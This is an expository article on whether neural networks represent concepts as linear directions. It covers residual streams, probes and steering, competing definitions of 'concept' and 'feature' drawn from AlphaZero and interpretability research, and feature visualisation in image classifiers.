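# Concepts as Units of Knowledge in Neural Networks, and the Evidence That Language Models Represent Them Linearly

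## Activations, directions and concepts

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the parameters using example data, but they don't specify what the network should learn from the data. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. They often report that a network "has" a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the French language, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

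The general claim that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also found that a large share of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method and does not test it.

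### Layers and activation vectors

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by parameters, adds up the products in many different combinations and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. Just as a list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of graph paper, a list of 4,000 gives a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. We can't picture that space, but lengths, angles and directions in it are calculated the same way. It is called the layer's latent space, and every sentence, photograph or chess position the network processes corresponds to a point in it.

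Researchers call the entries of the list neurons when the layer applies its nonlinear function to each entry separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. This is one reason researchers moved from looking for concepts in single neurons to looking for them in directions, which can run at any angle to the axes and so involve many neurons at once.

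The architecture of current language models supplies another. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector from a lookup table. Each of its layers then contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither module replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an output and adds it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is

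$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of layer $k$'s attention module and MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

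Whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there for later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Every module also takes its input from the stream through a linear map, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that acts on it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing, and there is little point in asking what any one of them means. A direction may still mean something, because rotating it along with everything else preserves its role in the model. Since all layers share the stream, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats a direction computed from one layer's activations as a direction in the stream as a whole.

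### What "linear" can mean

In a toy layer with only two numbers, the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) might carry the concept "this text is in French". Its length is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so v is a unit vector. The dot product measures how much of v an activation contains by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The activation (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, while (2, −1) scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Geometrically, the score is a projection, the length of the shadow that the activation casts on the line through v, so any part of the activation at right angles to v adds nothing to the score. If a concept is represented linearly in the first sense, its strength can be measured this way.

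The second sense concerns writing a concept into an activation. Adding 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), to the second activation gives (3.2, 0.6), and the new score is 1.92 + 0.48 = 2.4. By arithmetic, adding 2v raises the score by exactly 2 from any starting point. The hypothesis predicts that the model's output also becomes more French, which has to be tested empirically.

The third sense is that concepts combine by addition. Let a second direction, u = (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to v, represent formality. The activation (2, −1) equals 0.4v − 2.2u, so the text is barely French and quite informal. Adding 2v leaves the score along u at −2.2, so the text becomes more French without becoming more formal. Directions that are not at right angles interfere. For example, the same addition would raise the score of a concept along (1, 0) from 2 to 3.2. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*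 (2026) states the hypothesis in this sense, with the activation vector equal to the sum of the vectors of all the concepts it encodes.

In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch distinguishes three notions of linear representation in the literature: parallel differences between word vectors (king minus queen runs parallel to man minus woman), prediction of a concept by logistic regression, and vectors that change one attribute of the output when added. People often treat these as one property. According to Veitch, nothing obvious connects them in advance, but a suitable choice of geometry can unify them.

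Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a reading direction and a writing direction are different kinds of object, and that matching one to the other requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles in the space. The toy layer illustrates this. Suppose we double the scale of the first coordinate and adjust the next layer so that the network behaves exactly as before. The activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and the vector that writes the concept changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 0.8). The weights that read the concept must change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8) to keep the result at 5, since 6 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The writing and reading vectors were identical before the change and now point in different directions, even though the network behaves the same.

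A linear representation also doesn't have to be one-dimensional. The definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the two, as Chris Olah, a co-author, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In that update, Olah requires that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that a more intense concept have a longer vector. A concept that spreads over a plane, with different values at different angles, could meet both requirements.

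The way neurons compute gives a reason to expect at least some linearity. A neuron first takes a dot product between its weights and the incoming activations. Elhage and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that if a concept lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it out in that single step, whereas a concept in some curved arrangement would take more than one. This suggests that linearly stored concepts take less computation to use, but it does not show that training always stores them that way.

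### Probes, steering and the word "feature"

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from a network's activation vectors while the network stays fixed. For example, training a probe on the activations for French and English sentences yields the direction that best separates the two languages. The probe's accuracy on new sentences measures how well a flat boundary through latent space can separate them.

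Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare such probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted one after each of a series of layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the category of the photograph. The error rate on validation images fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Later layers can't contain information about the photograph that the pixels lacked, but they represent that information in a format that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person would take much longer to recognize the lion from it.

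So a linear probe tests only for information in an accessible form. Its accuracy also needs a baseline, because training may not account for all of it. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Steering means adding a concept vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its output. Unlike probing, steering changes the model's computation, so it can show that later layers respond to the direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a related experiment in which Anthropic researchers held the strength of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Such a large change shows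 that the direction can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction does at normal strengths.

Researchers use "feature" for two things. In the bridge example, it can mean a property of the input, namely that the sentence mentions the bridge, or the direction inside Claude that becomes active when Claude processes the sentence. *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly uses the word for properties of the input, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" for the unit of information and "feature" for the geometric structure that carries it. The second usage is safer because it leaves open whether a given structure carries the concept it is labeled with.

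It is often hard to tell which concept a direction represents. A direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might represent "bridge" or "famous landmark" instead. Beckmann and Queloz therefore look for a direction that responds to the bridge under many descriptions, in different languages and in pictures, and that reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. On their account, a direction that passes both checks could still merely correlate with the concept unless it also plays a causal role in what the model does.

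### The claim and its parts

Researchers working on the chess program AlphaZero defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, roughly information that helps solve a task, with anything irrelevant removed. They assumed that the network represents each concept as a direction in latent space. The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which networks represent all the concepts they use as directions, and a weak version, in which they represent only some of them this way.

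The distinction comes from Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), which calls the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative. The essay mainly argues against a form of the strong version that also assumes every such direction has a single meaning that people can interpret. Smith later commented that "is wrong" would have made a better title. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is very hard to refute, since a defender can reply that any counterexample was not among the "some". They propose making each claim local by naming the model, the layer, the concept and the set of inputs. For example, "French is linear in language models" is nearly untestable, but an experiment could refute the same claim about layer 12 of one model on one collection of sentences.

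Even a local claim has several parts, and some can be true while others are false. One part is that the concept is present in the activations at all. The most direct evidence for this comes from probes and from feature visualisation, in which researchers generate or collect inputs that activate a neuron strongly. A probe's success is better evidence than its failure, because a failed probe may only have been too simple. But Barez and colleagues warn that a very flexible probe may compute the concept from activations that do not contain it in any interesting sense.

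Another part is that the network uses the concept. If every computation after the toy layer read only along u, a probe would still find French along v with perfect accuracy. Yet adding 2v would change nothing downstream, since the reading along u would stay at −2.2. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation from representation use, and criticize the literature for often conflating them. Only interventions, such as steering or deleting a direction, provide evidence about use. Even if a deletion leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the concept, because it may hold the same information in a second place.

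It is harder to test whether the concept is a single unit. The sum v + u = (−0.2, 1.4) is also a direction, so a probe for "formal French" would find it even if the network never handled the combination as one thing. Smith raises the same difficulty about "dog", which might be one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. Studies address this question by decomposing activations without a predefined list of concepts. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Teaching experiments test whether the concept is useful by checking whether another learner improves after seeing examples that strongly exhibit it.

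Last, the representation has to be linear. A network can contain and use information that it does not represent linearly. Suppose the toy layer placed French sentences at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and English ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two languages, but the product of the coordinates does, since it is positive for French and negative for English. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes can expose such cases, and researchers are trying to work out mathematically when training should avoid them. Some real concepts do not fit a single direction. For example, the counterexamples listed by Lee and colleagues include language models that represent the days of the week around a circle.

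## Definitions of a concept and a feature

Researchers must decide what counts as a concept before they can test whether a network represents one as a direction, and their definitions differ considerably. Some definitions include any property of the input that a researcher chooses, some require the property to be useful, and some add conditions on what the network does with it. Two studies can therefore agree on the facts about a network and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it represents a concept as a direction.

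### A unit of knowledge

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means information that helps to solve a task, and "unit" means that the concept is minimal and leaves out anything irrelevant. For example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. Schut and colleagues developed this definition to search for chess ideas that people do not yet have. They looked for them in the activations of AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself.

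*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, keeps the definition but changes the example. The person who grasps the concept now uses it to identify beaks. This weakens the requirement. In the 2023 wording, a concept has to help with something else, so a candidate can fail. If the task may be to recognise the concept itself, no candidate can fail, because knowing what a six-sided cloud is always helps in spotting one. The definition can therefore rule out candidates only if someone fixes the task beforehand. In chess, the task is to find good moves, which is demanding enough for a candidate to fail.

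Minimality also depends on the task. Beak colour is irrelevant for separating birds from mammals, but it helps to tell a male blackbird from a female one. So "unit of knowledge" is short for "unit of knowledge for a given task".

The definition doesn't include a way to measure either property. Schut and colleagues say it can be put into practice in many ways, and they choose to show that another agent can learn the concept and then does better at a task. Their pupils were earlier versions of AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters. They reason that a concept that transfers in this way must be useful and self-contained. But transfer is better evidence of usefulness than of minimality, because a lesson that combines two ideas can still help a student. As a mathematical proxy for minimality, they favor vectors with a small L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.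 A failed transfer also proves little, because the pupil may not have been ready or the examples may have been poor.

The definition does not require that people can name or understand the concept, because Schut and colleagues were looking for knowledge that only the machine has. As a result, nobody can check the results by reading a label. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. For another, they show two positions and concede that it may not be clear what the positions have in common. A reader who can't see what two examples share can't tell whether they illustrate one concept or two, so the claim that each vector is a single unit depends entirely on the tests.

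It is also unclear what kind of thing a unit of knowledge is. Knowledge in the everyday sense is usually knowledge of facts, but a beak is a category, which is neither true nor false. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, follow the philosopher David Chalmers in pointing out that talk of "features" blurs this difference. A representation could stand for an object, a property or a relation, or for a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The AlphaZero concepts seem to be of another kind, because Schut and colleagues look for concepts that motivate a plan, or deliberate sequence of moves. Evidence that networks store categories as directions would not automatically show that they store facts or plans the same way.

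### Functions, neurons and reusable units

An earlier study of AlphaZero used a much looser definition. For McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a concept is any function, chosen by the user, that takes the network's input and returns a number. One of their examples detects whether the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop:

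$$c(z_0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the player to move has a bishop pair in } z_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ is the chess position as the network receives it. Other concepts in the study return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as the score that the conventional chess engine Stockfish gives to a position. The functions that McGrath and colleagues chose all capture some chess knowledge, but the formal definition also allows a function that returns 1 whenever the number of pawns on the board is prime.

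This permissive definition lets anyone compute the correct value for any position and compare a probe's prediction with it. It also leaves open whether AlphaZero has the concept, because it doesn't refer to the network's internals. The drawback is that researchers can only look for concepts they can write down.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues rejected the same definition, that a feature is any function of the input. It would make "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" features just as much as "cat" and "car", but they look like mixtures. The definition also doesn't explain why the same features keep forming in separately trained networks. They also rejected limiting features to properties that people understand. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described, and it would be odd to deny that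 this is a feature.

Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. For example, neurons that respond to curves appear consistently in sufficiently sophisticated image classifiers. They hope that a property that currently shares a polysemantic neuron with others would have its own neuron in a larger network. They admit that the definition is slightly circular and say they are not very attached to it.

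The definition is also hard to apply in practice because it refers to a network that nobody may ever build. No experiment on an existing model can settle whether "formal French" would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large one. It is also unclear how large "sufficiently large" is. A large network might have a neuron for dogs, a larger one might have a neuron for each breed, and an even larger one might have neurons for individual dogs.

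Barez and colleagues, in their survey of interpretability research, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that one can identify across different contexts. They emphasize reuse, whereas Schut and colleagues emphasize usefulness. Barez and colleagues give the example of the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river depending on the sentence, while the concept of a financial institution stays the same across sentences. Under this definition, something that matters in only one chess position is not a concept. Schut and colleagues also discard vectors of that kind, so in practice the two definitions largely agree on this point. Both also include concepts that people have no words for.

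Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" for the structure that carries a concept. Formally, a feature's activation must predict the presence or expression of the concept and be causally relevant to it. A looser gloss on the same page is not quite consistent with this definition, because it restricts features to concepts that humans can interpret. Taken literally, the gloss would allow a network to have nameless concepts but no features that carry them. The formal definition doesn't include this restriction and fits better with the rest of what they say.

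### Content and vehicle

Philosophers have long distinguished between the content of a representation and its vehicle. On a road sign, the painted metal is the vehicle and the bend ahead is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and the content is the condition outside the network that it represents. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Williams, which attributes the use of "feature" for both vehicle and content to a confusion of the two. The question of what a language model represents about its users is separate from whether it does so with single neurons or with directions that don't align with any one neuron.

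Of the definitions above, McGrath and colleagues' functions and Elhage and colleagues' input properties are contents, while Barez and colleagues' features are vehicles. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature with fewer requirements, as any subspace of the network's representation, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Whether the subspace means anything is left to further evidence, so even a direction picked at random is a feature by this definition.

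The number of directions that a method finds in a model is not the number of concepts the model has, because contents and vehicles do not match one to one. One content can have several vehicles. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not make it the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, is a single vehicle with several contents.

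To say that a vehicle has a certain content, one needs a rule that connects the two. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, offers one. He declines to say what a concept is and relies on what concepts do. They sort things, so that "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London and not to a tram. They also enable people to perform tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen, and may manage positive numbers but not negative ones, so having a concept is a matter of degree. A part of a model then represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

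- **Coactivation:** the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

For example, in a network that adds numbers, the part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and removing that part leaves the network unable to add. Barez and colleagues set nearly the same two conditions, requiring a feature to be predictive and causally relevant.

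Both conditions can hold without determining whether a direction represents cats, dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list several possible factors that could determine this: the inputs that activate the direction, the outputs it leads to, the examples in the training data, or its relations to other vehicles. Philosophers have not settled on one. The problem also arises in ordinary experiments. Freiesleben describes a researcher who derives a concept vector for "basketball" from a set of labelled photographs. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, the vector may represent orange. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about text. Testing whether a model separates sentiment from topic requires texts in which one of them changes and the other doesn't.

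### Unused information, nameless patterns and shortcuts

Stockfish gives each position an "imbalance" score, which compares the two sides' mixtures of pieces. McGrath and colleagues could predict this score from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last layer of its main trunk. They also approximated AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning with a weighted combination of six Stockfish concepts. Imbalance received a very small weight after 32,000 training steps, and the weight soon fell back to about zero. The early layers seem to contain the information, but AlphaZero does not seem to use it directly to evaluate positions. This evidence is only correlational, and it does not rule out an influence on the choice of move.

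Suppose that AlphaZero does not use imbalance. It is still a concept for McGrath and colleagues, because they never required use. It could also be a concept for Schut and colleagues, because their definition requires only that the information can help to solve a task, not that this network uses it, and knowing about imbalance might well help a student play better. Their search method is less likely to find such unused concepts, though, because it starts from lines of play that AlphaZero ranks above others. Under Freiesleben's second condition, the early layers do not represent imbalance. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, it is a concept for which the network has no feature.

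The stricter verdict is better for explaining what a network does, because information that plays no part in a computation can't explain its result. Joshi and colleagues apply this standard to refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a chatbot will refuse, researchers may conclude that they can decode refusal from the layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to assert more than the method had established, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

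The definitions split differently over patterns that people have no name for. Freiesleben imagines a classifier that separates sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture typical of sweaters that people ignore, probably because other cues are easier to see from a distance. He cites Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded in 2019 that image classifiers do pick up such patterns and that the patterns also predict the right answer on new photographs.

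A useful, reusable texture that no one has noticed is a concept for both Schut and colleagues and Barez and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues rejected a human-centred definition they had considered so that they could include such cases. In Freiesleben's terms, the texture is a concept but not a human one, because a human concept needs at least one person who uses it and can communicate about it. A concept can become human over time. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and a chess idea becomes one when grandmasters learn it from AlphaZero. The definition of McGrath and colleagues allows the texture in principle, since a texture detector is a function of the input, but excludes it in practice, because no one can write the function for a pattern that no one has noticed. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts of this kind outnumber the ones people have. If so, testing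 only familiar concepts provides little evidence about what share of a network's concepts are linear.

It is harder to say whether a shortcut counts as useful knowledge. In one well-known case, which Freiesleben also cites, an image classifier learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Snow is a good unit of knowledge for labelling those photographs, because it is simple and informative, but it is worthless for telling huskies from wolves in a zoo. Whether the classifier has learned something useful therefore depends on which of these was its task, and the training data alone don't determine that.

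Freiesleben's two conditions don't settle the question either if researchers apply them only to the same photographs. The animal always appears with snow in these pictures, so a part of the network that detects snow is active whenever the animal is present, and removing that part stops the classifier from recognising the animal. The part therefore passes both tests as a representation of the animal, although it responds only to snow. Photographs of the same animal on grass would expose the error. Any experiment meant to show what a direction represents needs inputs like these, in which the intended concept and its likely stand-ins appear separately.

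The philosopher Florian Boge makes a more radical proposal, which Freiesleben summarises as the claim that networks learn "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. A proxy serves as a concept in the inferences a network makes in certain contexts, but it does not capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. Snow is a crude proxy for an animal. A detector that recognised huskies correctly in every photograph would be a far better one, but on this view it would still be a proxy, because it would not connect huskies with being mammals or needing food.

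Boge's standard is the strictest of these, and how strongly it counts against a network having concepts probably depends on what the network can do. A classifier that only labels pictures can capture few relations between concepts. A language model that answers questions about what huskies eat and how they differ from wolves can capture many more, and it is less clear what it would still lack. If having a concept comes in degrees, as Freiesleben holds, then a proxy that captures more and more of a concept's relations may eventually count as a concept. The linear representation hypothesis could hold either way, because a direction could represent a proxy as well as a concept. But the distinction affects whether a direction that a researcher labels "husky" represents what a reader understands by that word.

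### Whether minimality picks out one set of units

Suppose a network classifies pictures into four kinds: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One of its layers stores two numbers. The first, $r$, is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second, $s$, is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube gives the activation (1, 1), and a red egg gives (1, −1).

The layer can be described as having two features, colour and shape, which is the most obvious description, or four features, one for each kind of object, with exactly one active at a time. Both descriptions reproduce the activations perfectly. If the layer also records small details, such as whether a surface is furry or slightly translucent, then each of, say, twenty test pictures has its own activation. A list of twenty features, one per picture, would then reproduce the activations better than either of the shorter lists.

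Minimality ought to choose between these descriptions, but there are two ways to count. One can count the units in the whole list, or the units that are active for a single picture. There is also a further list, made of the mixtures $u = (r + s)/2$ and $w = (r - s)/2$:

| Description of the layer | Units in the list | Units active for one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 2 |
| Four kinds of object | 4 | 1 |
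| Twenty individual pictures | 20 | 1 |
| The mixtures $u$ and $w$ | 2 | 1 |

The mixtures do at least as well as every other description on both counts. But $u$ is 1 for red cubes, −1 for blue eggs and 0 for everything else, which hardly anyone would call a natural concept. The mixtures are the same kind of combination as "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which Elhage and colleagues wanted to exclude. A definition based only on brevity would include such combinations and even favor them.

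Requiring a concept to be useful rules out some of the candidates. Memorising twenty pictures doesn't help a student with the twenty-first, so a test on new examples, which Schut and colleagues used in their teaching experiments, excludes the list of individual pictures. The test doesn't separate the properties from the kinds, because learning either one helps. A student who learns to see colour can narrow four answers down to two, and a student who learns what a red cube looks like can pick out one kind in four. A task such as collecting everything red, whatever its shape, might separate them, because a student could use colour directly but would have to combine two of the four kinds.

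One could also require that the units vary independently. If all four kinds are equally common, knowing an object's colour doesn't help you predict its shape, but if $u$ is 1, $w$ must be 0. This requirement favours colour and shape, but only because of the pictures in the collection. If they showed only red cubes and blue eggs, colour and shape would always change together, and no analysis of the activations could separate them.

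Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem. Suppose a method encodes data $x$ into a set of coordinates with a function $E$, rebuilds the data with a function $D$, and tries to make the error as small as possible. Then for any reversible transformation $T$ of the coordinates,

$$\|x - D(E(x))\|^2 = \|x - (D \circ T)(T^{-1} \circ E)(x)\|^2$$

because $T$ and its inverse cancel. The transformed coordinates may blend what the original ones kept apart, and yet the error is exactly the same. A preference for having few active units narrows the choice, but several different sets of units can still score equally well. To get a unique answer, researchers need further assumptions or more varied data. Sparse autoencoders, which combine a small error with few active units, face this difficulty directly.

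Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing can be described as a simple event or, at a lower level, as the result of many ion channels opening and closing. Neither description is the real one, and researchers choose between them according to what they want to explain. By analogy, the four kinds of object may be the right units for checking the network's answers case by case, while colour and shape may be the right units for predicting what it will do with a green cube.

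Joshi and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that the separation needed depends on the task, so a method for changing individual pieces of knowledge must isolate single units, while a method for sorting inputs into two classes can tolerate considerable mixing. But they insist that success on one set of examples does not show when a finding will fail on another, and they apply this to the grandmasters' improvement, among other results. On either view, the transfer experiments can show that a vector carries a unit of knowledge, but not that the unit belongs to the one correct list.

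### Why linearity is a separate assumption

In the 2025 paper, Schut and colleagues' full definition of a concept has two parts, knowledge and minimality. They separately assume that networks encode concepts linearly. They call this a strong assumption, defend it by the success of linear probes, and accept that they may overlook concepts stored in other ways. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe concepts as units of knowledge that a vector can represent, which makes linearity sound like part of the definition.

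They are right to separate usefulness and minimality from linearity, because the first two concern what the information is, while linearity concerns how a network stores it. Suppose a shop stocks only red cubes and blue eggs. "In stock" is useful to a customer, is a single yes or no, and is easy to teach. It is also a function of the input and can be reused from picture to picture. But in the layer that stores colour and shape, the stocked items lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), as the French sentences did in the earlier example, so the product $r \times s$ picks them out but no straight line does. "In stock" therefore satisfies the definitions of Schut, McGrath and Barez and their colleagues, although this layer does not represent it linearly.

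Definitions of the vehicle do not require linearity either. Barez and colleagues deliberately leave open what shape a feature has and mention curved surfaces as well as directions. Freiesleben allows a "part" of a model to be a mathematical relation between variables, such as the product of colour and shape. The subspaces of Joshi and colleagues are flat, but they may lie in coordinates computed from the raw activations, and something flat in the new coordinates can be curved in the old ones. The definition based on neurons comes closest to requiring linearity, because a neuron is an axis and so a direction. But this applies only to the imagined larger network and leaves open how the actual, smaller network stores the same property. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat as separate hypotheses that representations break down into features and that those features are directions.

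They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A different layer might have four numbers, one for each kind of object, so that a red cube gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and a blue egg gives (0, 0, 0, 1). "In stock" is then the sum of the first and last numbers, which is a linear readout. Every other yes-or-no property of the four kinds, however contrived, is also a linear readout. If the layer had a separate number for every picture, any function of the pictures would be linear, including one that assigns answers at random. A researcher who chooses the list of concepts after looking at the activations can therefore almost always find a list that makes the hypothesis true. The hypothesis is testable only if the researcher names the concept first and then checks the direction on inputs that were not used to find it.

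## Feature visualisation in image networks

McGrath and colleagues began with concepts they could write down and looked for them inside AlphaZero. Feature visualisation instead starts with a neuron or a direction in a trained network. Researchers search for the input that activates it most, then try to recognise a concept in that input. The method suits image networks because the input is a picture people can look at. Barez and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, partly to this work.

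### From noise to a picture

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains the method using GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which means it applies each of its detectors at every position in the image. A neuron is one detector at one position, and a channel is the same detector at all positions.

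Let $a(x)$ be the activation that the researcher wants to increase when the network processes image $x$. The method, also called activation maximisation, looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

where $R(x)$ is a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For a neuron, $a(x)$ is simply the neuron's activation. For a direction $v$ in a layer with activation vector $h(x)$, it is the score $v \cdot h(x)$.

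The search starts from an image of random noise. The computer works out the gradient, which tells it for every pixel how much the bracketed quantity would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction of the gradient and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Training uses gradients in a similar way, but it adjusts the network's parameters, which stay fixed here while the image changes. The search may stop at a local maximum, an image that scores higher than similar images but perhaps not higher than all others. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that one can only try to find such a maximum.

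Without a regulariser, the method mostly fails because the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe three ways to suppress these patterns. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, though this also discourages real edges. The second shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes keep growing. The third restricts the search to images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%. They also represented the image as waves and uncorrelated colours instead of pixels, which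 changes the direction of steepest ascent and gave better pictures.

The second network, the generator, produces the most realistic pictures, but it's hard to tell which parts of a picture come from it and which come from the network under study. Every regulariser has a milder version of this problem, because it reflects the researcher's prior assumptions about what a natural image looks like.

### Neurons, mixtures and random directions

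Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that looking through the dataset for photographs that excite the neuron is not enough, because photographs also contain things that merely accompany the cause, like the orange of the basketballs in the earlier example. A generated image should contain only what raises the activation.

But a single generated image can mislead too. One seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The researchers then generated several images for the same neuron at once, optimising them also to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For another neuron, the same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

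Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, returned to that neuron, number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, and described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle property shared by all three in the images, which show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. They called such neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues now use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects what the network does with both concepts. A visualisation can't show whether a neuron meets this added requirement.

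Polysemantic neurons suggested that the neuron might be the wrong unit, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert asked whether the directions of single neurons are more meaningful than other directions. Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions about as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found neurons interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's experience was between the two, in that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They also added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and got a black-and-white mosaic, as one would expect if concepts combine by addition.

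These results made directions the more general object of study, but they are weak evidence that any particular direction is a unit of the network. If random directions often yield interpretable pictures, then an interpretable picture can't show that its direction has a special role in the network. The random directions in the article were also hand-picked for interpretability, so they don't show how common interpretable directions are. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

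### Curve detectors and cars

*Zoom In* made three much bolder claims: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

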